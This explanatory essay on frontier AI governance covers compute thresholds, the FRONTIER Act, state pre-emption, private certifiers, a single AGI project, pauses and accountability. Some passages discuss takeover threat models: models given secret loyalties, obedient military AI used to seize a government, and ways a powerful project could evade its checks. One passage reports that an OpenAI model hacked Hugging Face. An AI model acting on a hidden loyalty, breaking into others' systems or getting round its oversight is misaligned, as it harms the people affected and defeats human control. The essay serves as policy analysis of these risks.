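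A fixed threshold can also cover too much. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold that once applied only to a few very large companies begins to apply to smaller firms, which may not be able to afford to comply. The threshold can therefore miss a dangerous model that was trained with less computing and cover a harmless one that was trained with more.

President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report training runs above a threshold, but President Trump repealed it in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order relies on a classified hacking test instead of a threshold. The EU also uses a threshold, which the European Commission can adjust.

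In July, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan sponsored the leading bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It returns to a compute threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later training as well as the original run, which corrects the mistake that reasoning models exposed, but it excludes the compute a model uses while answering.

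Under the bill, an official would review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. Raising it would help small firms as computing gets cheaper, but more efficient training could let capable models fall below it. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, then in about eight months a developer could use fewer than 10^26 operations to match a model that takes 2 × 10^26 today. Congress would have to pass another Act to lower the threshold enough to cover the new model. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with which Ball has also been affiliated, supports the bill but wants officials to be able to lower the threshold as well as raise it. He would also cover any model that scored high enough on official tests of dangerous capabilities.

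Ball would prefer to regulate companies rather than models, because companies change more slowly. The bill does this in part, since its most demanding duties apply only to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. But company size is also an imperfect proxy. King points out that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion before it earned anything, and would escape those duties.

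Capability tests come closer than compute to measuring danger, but someone must choose the tests and the passing score. A compute threshold is probably still useful for deciding which models to examine, because officials can check compute before training, but it is much less suitable for judging whether a model is safe.

### One rule-maker compared with many

If any single authority may be mistaken, it might seem safer to have several. Whether it is safer depends on how their mistakes combine.

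Suppose five independent bodies consider the same yes-or-no question about AI, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right. By the same arithmetic as for a council's vote, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. Separate governments don't usually hold a joint vote, but the majority's answer can still prevail if the minority copies it.

The gain disappears if all five rely on the same company's test results and so make the same mistakes. If they share a source half the time and judge independently the other half, the majority is right about 77 per cent of the time. A majority vote is also less reliable than a single body when each body is more often wrong than right. If each has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right only 32 per cent of the time.

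Now suppose the five bodies govern separate territories, and a dangerous model released in any one of them would harm the whole world. Each body has a 10 per cent chance of failing to prevent such a release. The chance that all five succeed is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance of disaster. A single authority with the same skill would fail 10 per cent of the time. For the five together to match it, each could fail only about 2 per cent of the time.

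Independent judgement improves the result in the majority example but worsens it in the dangerous-model example, because the model has five separate chances to be released. Having several rule-makers is therefore attractive for problems whose effects are local and reversible, such as how schools use chatbots, and least attractive for the release of a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

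The same arithmetic applies to excessive caution. If a developer needs approval from all five bodies to sell a useful model, and each wrongly refuses 10 per cent of the time, the model has a 41 per cent chance of being blocked. If approval from one body is enough, the chance that all five wrongly refuse is one in 100,000. Much of the American debate over state laws is about which of these situations developers are in.

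### State laws and federal pre-emption

In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court praised the freedom of a single state to try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Other states can then copy what works. But a state's experiment with frontier AI policy may put the rest of the country at risk, because a model released under one state's weak rules can do damage in every state.

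States have supplied ideas. California and New York adopted transparency laws for frontier models, and the Illinois legislature then passed a bill that added independent audits. IAPP's *A View from DC* describes how Obernolte and Trahan soon took up the audits and greatly expanded them in a draft federal bill. They did this before anyone could have seen whether the audits worked, so the states had so far contributed an untested proposal.

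The argument against leaving AI regulation to the states is that a developer usually makes one model for the whole country. Fifty sets of audits and reports would duplicate work, and contradictory demands might force the developer to build separate versions or withdraw from some states. The Office of Rep. Obernolte therefore presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent rules from differing between states, through pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law.

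Attempts at pre-emption have so far failed in Congress. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, recounts that House Republicans considered a new attempt in November 2025, after an earlier proposal to suspend state AI laws failed. They considered attaching it to the annual defence bill, and a group of members opposed this plan in a letter (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). The following month Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds.

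Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law. No court has settled the question. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over Colorado's law, but in May the state replaced it with a weaker one that relies mainly on notices. Colorado may have been correcting a mistake or avoiding a costly lawsuit, but either way, observers did not learn whether the original rules would have worked.

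Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against this. The July bill is narrower and would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause targets laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and protect children.

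This division roughly follows the arithmetic, because it leaves local problems to the states and gives the federal government those that could affect everyone. But it would also end state experiments on the subject officials understand least, so if Congress chose the wrong kind of audit, no state could demonstrate a better one.

In November Trahan called for "floor" pre-emption instead, under which stronger state laws would survive and weaker ones would give way. A floor would override rules that are too lax and still let states experiment with safer ones, but it would leave foolishly strict rules in place. Someone would also have to decide which laws are stronger. A law that made developers publish more details of their safety tests might protect the public better, or might help attackers. The bill's sponsors are rewriting it, and the question will pass to a House with a Democratic majority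 in January 2027.

### Private certifiers and liability

Ball's plan for private certification would keep several rule-makers without dividing them by territory. A government commission would license private bodies, each with its own safety standards, and developers could choose one of these bodies or none. A developer that met its certifier's standards and passed a yearly audit would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its users caused by misusing its models.

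Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to set standards for AI, since judges and juries with no particular expertise would write them, one case at a time. He compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners do not pay the victims when a criminal uses a phone to commit fraud. The protection from lawsuits he proposes would not cover a developer that was reckless or deceitful, or one whose model escaped and caused harm, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI.

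Ball expects competing certifiers to discover better methods than a single agency would, but they could also compete by being lenient. As a safeguard, he would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection from lawsuits. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a lenient certifier saves a developer $20 million a year and that losing protection would cost it $1 billion. The developer does better with a strict certifier only if the lenient one has more than a 2 per cent chance each year of losing its licence. The commission might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a certifier with several large clients, because that would expose them all to lawsuits at once.

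In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht supports Ball's general approach but doubts it would work where the stakes are highest. A company that believed it was about to transform the world might care little about a lawsuit years later, and could opt out. Government would then need the power and the skill to intervene before release. Leicht fears it might lose that skill if private bodies did all the ordinary work. Developers might also win exemptions by arguing that their models were too important to national security for private inspectors to see.

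### Regulatory markets

Hadfield's version, developed with Jack Clark of Anthropic, would prevent the opting out that worries Leicht, because every developer it covered would have to hire a licensed private regulator. The government would still decide how much risk is acceptable. It might require that a model not make building a biological weapon easier than existing tools do. Private regulators would work out which tests and precautions achieve that result, and would lose their licences if they failed.

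This division of labour addresses the knowledge problem because officials would need to know only whether a model was safe, not how to make it safe. Private regulators could raise money to invent new methods of testing, and would compete to make them cheap and effective. Hadfield accepts that private regulators might fall under the influence of their clients, but thinks this is no more likely than with public officials, since a private regulator that the government caught cheating would lose its whole business.

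The weak point is the assumption that officials can measure results. They can count accidents involving self-driving cars, but catastrophes are too rare to count. Suppose a careful regulator's clients have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless one's have a 2 per cent chance. After ten years, the careful regulator has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record, and the careless one 82 per cent. Officials can therefore infer very little from a clean record about which kind they have licensed. They would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to spare them.

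Developers would have the same difficulty, but they would notice immediately which regulator was cheaper. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

The FRONTIER Act would put a version of this idea into law. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier of their choice, which would propose its own methods for the government to approve. The government would have to revoke the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete, or if models the verifier had assessed proved too dangerous. In the second case, a verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. This would give verifiers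 a reason to report bad news about the clients who pay them. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

However, the bill sets a much vaguer goal than Hadfield recommends. It accepts a developer's precautions if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a possible cancer drug justifies a small chance of a pandemic. Unless the government gave them a more definite standard, the developer could hire whichever verifier gave the answer it preferred.

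## Whether a central authority would stay within its limits

Officials can revoke a careless verifier's licence, and legislators can repeal a foolish threshold. These remedies work only while the central authority obeys the people who are supposed to correct it.

A bad decision is one that an authority had the right to make but got wrong, such as withdrawing a harmless model because someone misread a test. An abuse of power is the use of authority for a purpose it was not granted for, such as withdrawing a model to punish its developer's politics. Entrenchment happens when a power becomes too difficult or too damaging to remove. It can happen without abuse, if an industry comes to depend so heavily on an honest agency that nobody dares to close it.

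Entrenchment makes other failures much more harmful because they take longer to correct. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bad policy does 10 units of harm a year. If each year brings a 25 per cent chance that someone corrects it, the policy will last four years on average and do 40 units of harm. If the chance is only 1 per cent, it will last a hundred years on average and do 1,000 units. An official who uses power to weaken a court or an opposition party lowers the chance of correction.

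### How control of AI could weaken the usual restraints

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider the effects of replacing the competing Western developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a single project. They expect the project to have much more power than any one company has today, partly because several existing restraints would weaken.

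Rivals are one restraint on an AI company, because they employ people who understand its models and who gain by exposing its faults. If there were only one project, almost everyone able to detect wrongdoing would work for it. This matters particularly for secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve one person or group while it appears to behave normally.

Outsiders would also have less access to the best systems. A company that holds back its best model risks losing customers to a competitor, but a monopoly could keep its best systems for itself and sell weaker ones. Journalists, judges and opposition parties would then have poorer tools than the project they were trying to scrutinise.

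The project would probably also grow closer to the state. Hadshar and Davidson point out that several projects would have to share one president's attention. A single project would get more of the government's attention and resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. Because Anthropic was a separate company, it could refuse to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance, and it could go to court when the Pentagon retaliated. A government laboratory director who refused the same request might simply lose the job.

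Finally, leaders would need fewer people to cooperate with them. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), a profile published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Anyone who needs that many workers has to convince them that the work is acceptable. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. An AI system trained only to obey would not refuse an order, or delay it as a reluctant bureaucracy can. The system's developer might not even know about the order, because government contracts often forbid developers to keep any data.

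Together, these changes could let a small group seize a government. 80,000 Hours describes three ways this might happen with military AI. A head of government could have the systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law. Someone at the developer could give the systems a secret loyalty, or a group with much better hacking tools than everyone else could take control of them or switch them off.

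All this is speculative. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and 80,000 Hours accepts that AI may prove less powerful than it fears, or that people who hold power today may defend it successfully. Armed forces still consist mostly of people, although Forethought mentions reports that the US military used Claude in its raid to capture Venezuela's president and in choosing targets in Iran.

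A slower kind of abuse seems more likely. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research finding that democracies now decline more often because elected leaders gradually expand their powers than because of classic coups. Cheap AI surveillance would help such a leader by letting officials search every opponent's messages and tax records for something to prosecute. This would not require robot soldiers or superintelligence.

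Power of this kind might also last longer than earlier dictatorships did. Workers can't threaten a regime with a strike if it doesn't need their labour, and an uprising has little chance against automated forces. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI systems could go on applying a dictator's values indefinitely after the dictator dies. If one state dominated the world, no foreign rival could overthrow it either.

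### The debate over a single project

Hadshar and Davidson examined several other effects of merging the Western developers. A merger would reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much, since regulation could also slow them down and competition sometimes encourages firms to be safer.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling America's chips might increase its lead, giving it more time to pause later. But China might pool its own chips in response, and a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to slow down. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but would attract more determined thieves.

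Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether a single project would be better. Their best guess, which they also call very uncertain, is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They think how well projects are designed matters more than how many there are.

Hadshar and Davidson list several ways they could be wrong. They may underestimate the danger of misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. They put the chance of it causing a catastrophe below 10 per cent, lower than many other people's estimates. Governments may also fail to restrain several competing companies. This doubt looks more serious now than it did in 2024, because by December 2026 Congress had still not passed a law restraining them. However, the same government's secretive review of frontier models in 2026 does not support giving it a monopoly. Hadshar and Davidson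 point out that a good version of either arrangement depends heavily on the government doing its job well.

Some supporters of a single project reply that such a project is inevitable, so people should start designing a good one early. Hadshar and Davidson agree that early design would help if a merger were certain, but they doubt that it is. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. The government can also work closely with AI companies through defence contracts without merging them.

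A single project's charter could require it to publish its risk analyses, forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in media companies, and let many firms sell access to its models. Hadshar and Davidson object that such limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that stops serving its customers loses them to a competitor, but a monopoly that ignores its charter faces consequences only if someone is able to impose them. They had not seen a convincing plan for stopping the project from ignoring its checks once it had become enormously powerful.

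### Indefinite pauses and lasting control

Opponents of an indefinite pause on advanced AI argue that it would eventually need a frightening central power of its own. If so, a ban might not avoid this problem, even though nobody would have the powerful systems.

The argument begins with the difficulty of ending a pause. If developers must first prove that their systems are safe, they may never be able to restart, because nobody knows how to prove that a capable system isn't hiding its intentions. Temporary measures can also become permanent for political reasons. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on extending the lives of its nuclear plants, and it eventually closed them all.

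Meanwhile, breaking the pause would get cheaper. Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train today. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the cost after ten years is about $62 million. If researchers also keep cutting the computation needed to a third each year, an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the cost falls to about $1,000. Neither trend is certain to last that long, but the calculation suggests that limits on chips would not be enough. The authorities would also have to stop people from discovering and sharing better methods, which is ordinarily a matter of free speech.

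Every government would have a strong incentive to cheat on a pause in AI development, since a country that developed AI alone might become extraordinarily rich. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, which offer a much smaller reward. Opponents of a pause therefore expect that enforcing one for several decades would require something like a world government with intrusive surveillance. After decades of such rule, the habits of a police state might persist even once the pause had ended.

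This objection is serious for a thirty-year pause but much weaker for a two-year one, which only a few companies would be able to break. Some bans have also lasted without a world government. No country has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1980, even though France and China refused to sign the 1963 treaty banning such tests. But that ban didn't require governments to give up anything like the wealth that AI might bring.

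Someone could also accept the whole argument and still want the pause, because a global police state would be less bad than extinction. The dispute is then about how strong the evidence of an approaching catastrophe must be to justify the pause. Supporters could also set an expiry date at the start, though this would not help much if frightened legislators kept extending it.

Some people worry that AI will centralise power even if no government tries to. They argue that developers can control AI systems much more easily than employers can control staff. A developer can choose everything a system sees, reward whatever behaviour it wants, alter the system's internal workings, and restore an earlier copy if something goes wrong. The best systems are also very expensive to build, so large organisations will benefit most from this control.

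On this view, some regulations would concentrate power and others would spread it out. A pause for all the leading companies would let smaller ones catch up, while a pause for half of them would let the other half pull further ahead. A panel that could reject any use of AI it considered inappropriate would be very dangerous, because every political faction would want to control it. The staff of an agency that existed only because AI was unsafe would have a reason never to announce that anyone had solved the problem. A narrow test for specific dangers would give them less room to do this.

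The claim that AI is easy to control has looked weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's model hacked Hugging Face. But unreliable AI may offer some protection against tyranny because people may hesitate to seize power with systems that could turn on them, as 80,000 Hours observes. A trained model is also much cheaper to run than to train, so its skills can spread widely if several companies compete to sell them.

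### The vulnerable world argument

Strong central control may still be necessary if some inventions are dangerous enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

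Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

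His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in ten million would use one, a world of eight billion people would have 800 attackers. Police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss eight, so prevention would have to be nearly perfect.

Bostrom imagines a system that might achieve this. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Other dangers would call for global governance instead, such as a new weapon that gave a large advantage to whichever state struck first.

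Bostrom does not recommend building a system of surveillance and world government. He considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, and does not judge whether the benefits of such control outweigh its drawbacks. He grants that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure if a harmful ideology captured it.

He also stresses that the argument supports only a narrow power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns. But equipment can usually be put to wider use. A camera that can recognise someone building a bomb can also recognise someone organising a protest, so keeping to the limit would depend on the people in charge of the camera.

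How far the argument applies to AI depends on what it takes to build dangerous AI. As long as building it takes a huge data centre, governments can watch a few buildings and chip factories and leave everyone else alone. Bostrom suggests something similar for biology, where a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone. If dangerous AI eventually costs only a few thousand dollars to build, it will be much more like the easy nuclear bomb.

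Bostrom does not think governments can safely wait until they see a black ball. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet they agreed to only limited disarmament during the decades of the Cold War. This is a good reason to prepare early, but doing so means creating an enormous power before anyone can show that it is needed, which makes it difficult to say what evidence would justify removing it. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

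### A coalition of democracies

William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's proposal for an international AGI project, expects a coalition of democracies to insist on checks, because each member would fear losing power to the others. He also thinks few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the typical leader in a coalition is less likely to be dangerous than a single leader picked at random.

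In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar argue that if AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, the first project to build AGI might soon be so far ahead that it became, in effect, a world government. If several governments had real control over the project, the others could resist when one became authoritarian. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was still not very reassuring in the countries most likely to join such a project, at 31 per cent.

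MacAskill's design would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together would have 67 per cent of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed.

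These rules would stop the United States from taking major decisions alone, but they would also let it veto them, since the other members together would have only 48 per cent. Enforcing the agreement counts as a major decision, so if the United States broke the rules, the other members could not formally act against it without its vote.

The design's physical safeguards would probably restrain it more. The project would encrypt its models' weights and give part of them to each founding government, perhaps by secret sharing. In the simplest version, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each government knows one other point on the line. Any two governments can draw the line and find the secret, but one point alone reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. If a polynomial curve of degree *k* − 1 replaces the line,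 *k* governments must cooperate. With nine founders and *k* set at six, a government would need at least five partners to unlock a stored model.

The protection is weaker once the founders have combined their pieces to run the model, because whoever controls the computers might secretly keep a copy. MacAskill would put half of the computers in the United States, install kill switches in the data centres, and give the leaders of every founding country access to the switches. That would be a strong check, but it would also let one nervous or hostile government halt useful work. MacAskill suspects the United States would refuse it, and mentions a milder version in which each country could destroy only its own share of the chips. Under that version, a dominant member could carry on with its own share.

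The allies would have other means of pressure. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and the project would need new chips for as long as it was expanding. This leverage would be greatest before the project became very powerful and might disappear if the project learned to make everything itself.

MacAskill only tentatively favours his own proposal. He worries that an untested institution might decide badly, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. He has also become more hesitant since writing it, because he now thinks that rapid self-improvement may have smaller effects and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

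### Whether private power is safer

Leaving AI to companies would not spread power very widely. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces.

The forum post *The coup that arrived early* criticises Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected organisations. It draws on a 2025 Forethought report by Davidson and colleagues, which treats exclusive access to powerful AI as a risk factor for coups. The post accepts that Anthropic's intentions seem genuine, but argues that a small private coalition still controlled dangerous capabilities that others lacked. Anthropic had a good reason to restrict the model, but that does not make the company accountable for choosing who gets it.

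MacAskill and Hadshar add that nobody designed company boards to govern political power or has tested whether they can. A chief executive with obedient AGI might outwit the directors or ignore them.

Even so, a company has no army or police force. MacAskill and Hadshar themselves think a private developer is the least likely to become a world government, because its own state can monitor it and take it over. In June 2026 the American government got Anthropic to switch off its two best models the same day it sent the company a letter. Companies have no such power over the government, so a project inside the government would lack this restraint unless courts, legislators or other countries could provide it.

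80,000 Hours notes that more government oversight of companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on who can challenge and correct decisions.

### Dividing the power

If governments and companies are both dangerous when they have too much power, it makes sense to divide power between them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests keeping public, private and open-source developers in competition, with some central bodies to prevent catastrophes. Several developers would also produce more new ideas, but they matter here mainly because each could expose or resist the others.

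Hadshar and Davidson mention a compromise in which a single project would only pre-train models and test them for catastrophic dangers. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of development, produces a general model from vast amounts of data. The project would have to share access to nearly its best models with several private companies, which would adapt them to particular uses and sell them.

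The arrangement is attractive because Western developers would no longer race to train ever larger models, while customers would still have a choice of suppliers. The project could not charge monopoly prices or use its profits to influence politics. If five or more companies sold the technology, no single company could easily decide who got to use it.

The boundary would be hard to enforce, however. The project would have to do some later training to test its models, and it would probably want its own AI researchers to speed up the work. It would then have the world's best AI workers before anyone else. It could also favour one company or delay another's access, and claim that safety required it. Outside auditors might notice, but someone would still need the power to act on their report.

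The proposal would work better if the companies held copies of the weights instead of only connecting to the project's computers, because they could then keep using the models they had if the project cut them off. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a related rule that would require a dominant developer to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. This would limit the developer's lead, but every extra copy would give thieves another target.

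Whether a check would survive a determined attempt to ignore it depends mostly on what outsiders could do without the project's permission:

| Check | If the project ignores it |
|---|---|
| Charter that forbids lobbying | Someone must sue, and other officials must enforce the ruling |
| Promise to share access with companies | The companies lose access |
| AI trained to refuse unlawful orders | The project retrains the AI |
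| Weights already held by companies | The companies can keep using them |
| Pieces of a key held by allies | Stored models stay locked |
| Rival developers | Rivals can still expose or resist the project |

The first three checks rely on promises, and the others on power that someone else already has. Promises are still useful because most officials obey the law most of the time, and a clear rule helps honest staff recognise an illegal order. Forethought suggests training government AI to follow the law as well as its instructions, which could partly replace the check that soldiers provide when they refuse to fire. But this works only if the person giving the orders cannot also change the training.

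Many checks can give a false sense of safety if one person can disable them all. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that dividing power helps only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. It describes this as a hitting-set problem, where a hitting set is a group that includes at least one necessary member of every route.

Suppose an American president orders the project to spy on political opponents. A court could forbid it, but federal marshals, who work for the Justice Department, might have to enforce the ruling. Congress could cut off the money, but the Treasury would have to stop the payments. If the president controls both departments, he can block both routes, and adding more judges would not help. A kill switch in an allied country would be outside his control, as would a rival company with its own models and data centres, unless he could order it to shut down.

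Checks that rely on independent power carry their own risks. An ally could use a kill switch for blackmail, and each additional developer could release something dangerous. These checks would also have to be in place before the project became powerful, because afterwards nobody could create them without its consent.

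## What accountability requires

An allied kill switch might stop a central authority that was trying to seize power, but most failures would be much smaller. Officials might misread a test, favour one company slightly, or keep a restriction for months after the danger had passed. To correct these failures, someone outside the authority has to find out what the officials did, ask them why, and be able to act if the answer is poor.

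*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a person or a body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can question and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

Suppose a licensing agency refuses to let a company release a model, and the forum is a committee of the legislature. The agency has to give the committee its test results and its reasons. The committee can call the agency's director to a hearing, ask why a similar model passed, and reject the explanation. The agency must then face possible consequences, such as a budget cut or a new director.

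Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because some effective forums cannot punish anyone. In many countries an ombudsman cannot impose penalties but often obtains redress. An audit office that finds waste usually relies on parliament to put pressure on the minister. A forum doesn't have to use its power often, but if officials could never face consequences, they would only be supplying information.

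This meaning is narrower than the everyday one, in which accountability can mean almost anything good about a government. An agency that posts all its test results online is transparent, but it isn't accountable unless someone can make its director answer for them. A minister who tells the agency beforehand which models to approve controls it, whereas accountability concerns what the agency has already done. An agency can also be popular and have a legitimate right to decide without answering to anyone.

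Popularity is a poor substitute for accountability. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, asks what evidence people need in order to place their trust well. An authority could win trust with good publicity while hiding its mistakes, so whether officials deserve trust matters more than whether they have it. O'Neill also observes that people's behaviour shows whether they trust something only when they have an alternative. Someone who distrusts tap water can buy bottled water, but nobody could opt out of a single AI authority, so widespread compliance would be poor evidence that people trusted it.

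Accountability reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it. Auditors can check officials, but someone must then check the auditors, and O'Neill thinks this problem has no complete solution.

### Who can demand an account

Officials might have to answer to the people who gave them their power, or to the people their decisions affect. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, call these the delegation and participation models. In a democracy, the two groups are largely the same voters, so the difference seldom matters in domestic politics.

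Governments created and fund the World Bank, and the richest of them control its board, but its decisions mostly affect people in poor countries. Grant and Keohane note that senior officials who severely antagonised the American government, such as the chief economist Joseph Stiglitz, had to resign. Under the delegation model, those resignations show accountability working as it should, though a farmer whose land was flooded by a bank-funded dam would probably disagree.

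An American licensing agency would have the same problem with people in other countries. But it is hard to give everyone affected a say. As Grant and Keohane point out, anyone who buys petrol could then claim a part in the decisions of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They suggest more modest steps, such as publishing draft rules for comment. An AI authority could also be required to answer complaints from foreigners publicly, though they would still have little power to act on a bad answer.

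Grant and Keohane conclude that international organisations are generally more accountable than powerful states, despite their reputation. Governments supervise the World Bank and can withhold its money. When the United States went to war with Iraq in 2003, France, Germany and Russia could do little except deny the war legitimacy. The draft superintelligence treaty would similarly make the Director-General quite accountable to the Council, which could dismiss them. The American and Chinese governments on the Council would answer to each other and to their own institutions, but hardly at all to the rest of the world.

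### Independence and other hard cases

Central banks combine independence with accountability. In Britain the government sets an inflation target, and the Bank of England chooses interest rates without taking instructions. If inflation is more than one percentage point from the target, the governor must write the finance minister an open letter explaining why. Members of Parliament question the governor, and Parliament can change the bank's mandate.

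The bank is therefore independent when it decides and accountable afterwards, though the consequences of a mistake are fairly mild. Grant and Keohane describe judges similarly, as trustees who answer for whether they did their duty rather than whether they pleased whoever appointed them. The arrangement depends on limiting the grounds for punishment. If a president can dismiss an agency's head over any decision he dislikes, officials will try to guess what he wants, and he will control the agency rather than hold it to account.

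An AI testing agency could work the same way, with a legislature setting the acceptable level of risk. Its performance would be harder to judge than a central bank's, because statisticians publish inflation every month, but nobody can directly measure how close an AI model came to causing a catastrophe.

A secret court that approves surveillance after hearing only from the government is a more awkward case. The surveillance agency is accountable to the judges if it must report what it did with each warrant and they can withdraw its permission, since a forum need not be public. But the judges know little beyond what the agency tells them, and the people under surveillance never learn that there is anything to contest. The judges are accountable only if an appeal court or a legislative committee can see their rulings and respond.

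A secret tribunal for AI models would also be biased towards approval. A developer whose model it blocked would know about the decision and could argue against it, but the people at risk from a model it wrongly approved would not know and so could not object. The tribunal would therefore hear many more complaints that it was too cautious than that it was too lenient.

A veto can restrain others without making its holder accountable. Grant and Keohane class the American president's veto as a check, because it stops an action beforehand, and impeachment as accountability, because it punishes conduct afterwards. If nobody can remove or overrule a veto-holder, that person can demand explanations from everyone else without having to give any. Instead of removing the veto-holder, the other members of a council could require them to give reasons and then override the veto by a large majority.

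### How accountable officials can still decide badly

Officials may be fully accountable to a forum with the wrong goals. A legislature concerned mainly with beating China could question a licensing agency thoroughly and then punish it for being careful.

A forum may also reward officials for the wrong reasons. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1 per cent chance of doing society 200 units of harm, and otherwise brings 10 units of benefit. Approving it would benefit society by about 8 units on average. But the official who approves it would lose 50 units in reputation and career prospects if it did harm, and gain only 0.1 if it didn't. The official would lose about 0.4 units on average by approving it, so a self-interested official refuses. If the public could see delays easily but the harm would take years to appear, the same official might approve too much.

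*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging officials on how they made a decision instead of on its outcome. The test would be whether they disclosed the evidence, stated their uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. This is meant to avoid giving officials the same incentive as a surgeon judged on his death rate, who can keep it low by turning away the sickest patients.

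That seems better than blaming officials for bad luck, but it could encourage them to produce impressive files instead of good decisions. O'Neill describes how demanding procedures led British police to prepare fewer cases, and how waiting-list targets gave hospitals a reason to favour quick treatments over urgent ones. An AI agency with a target for the number of models it reviewed would probably review them less carefully.

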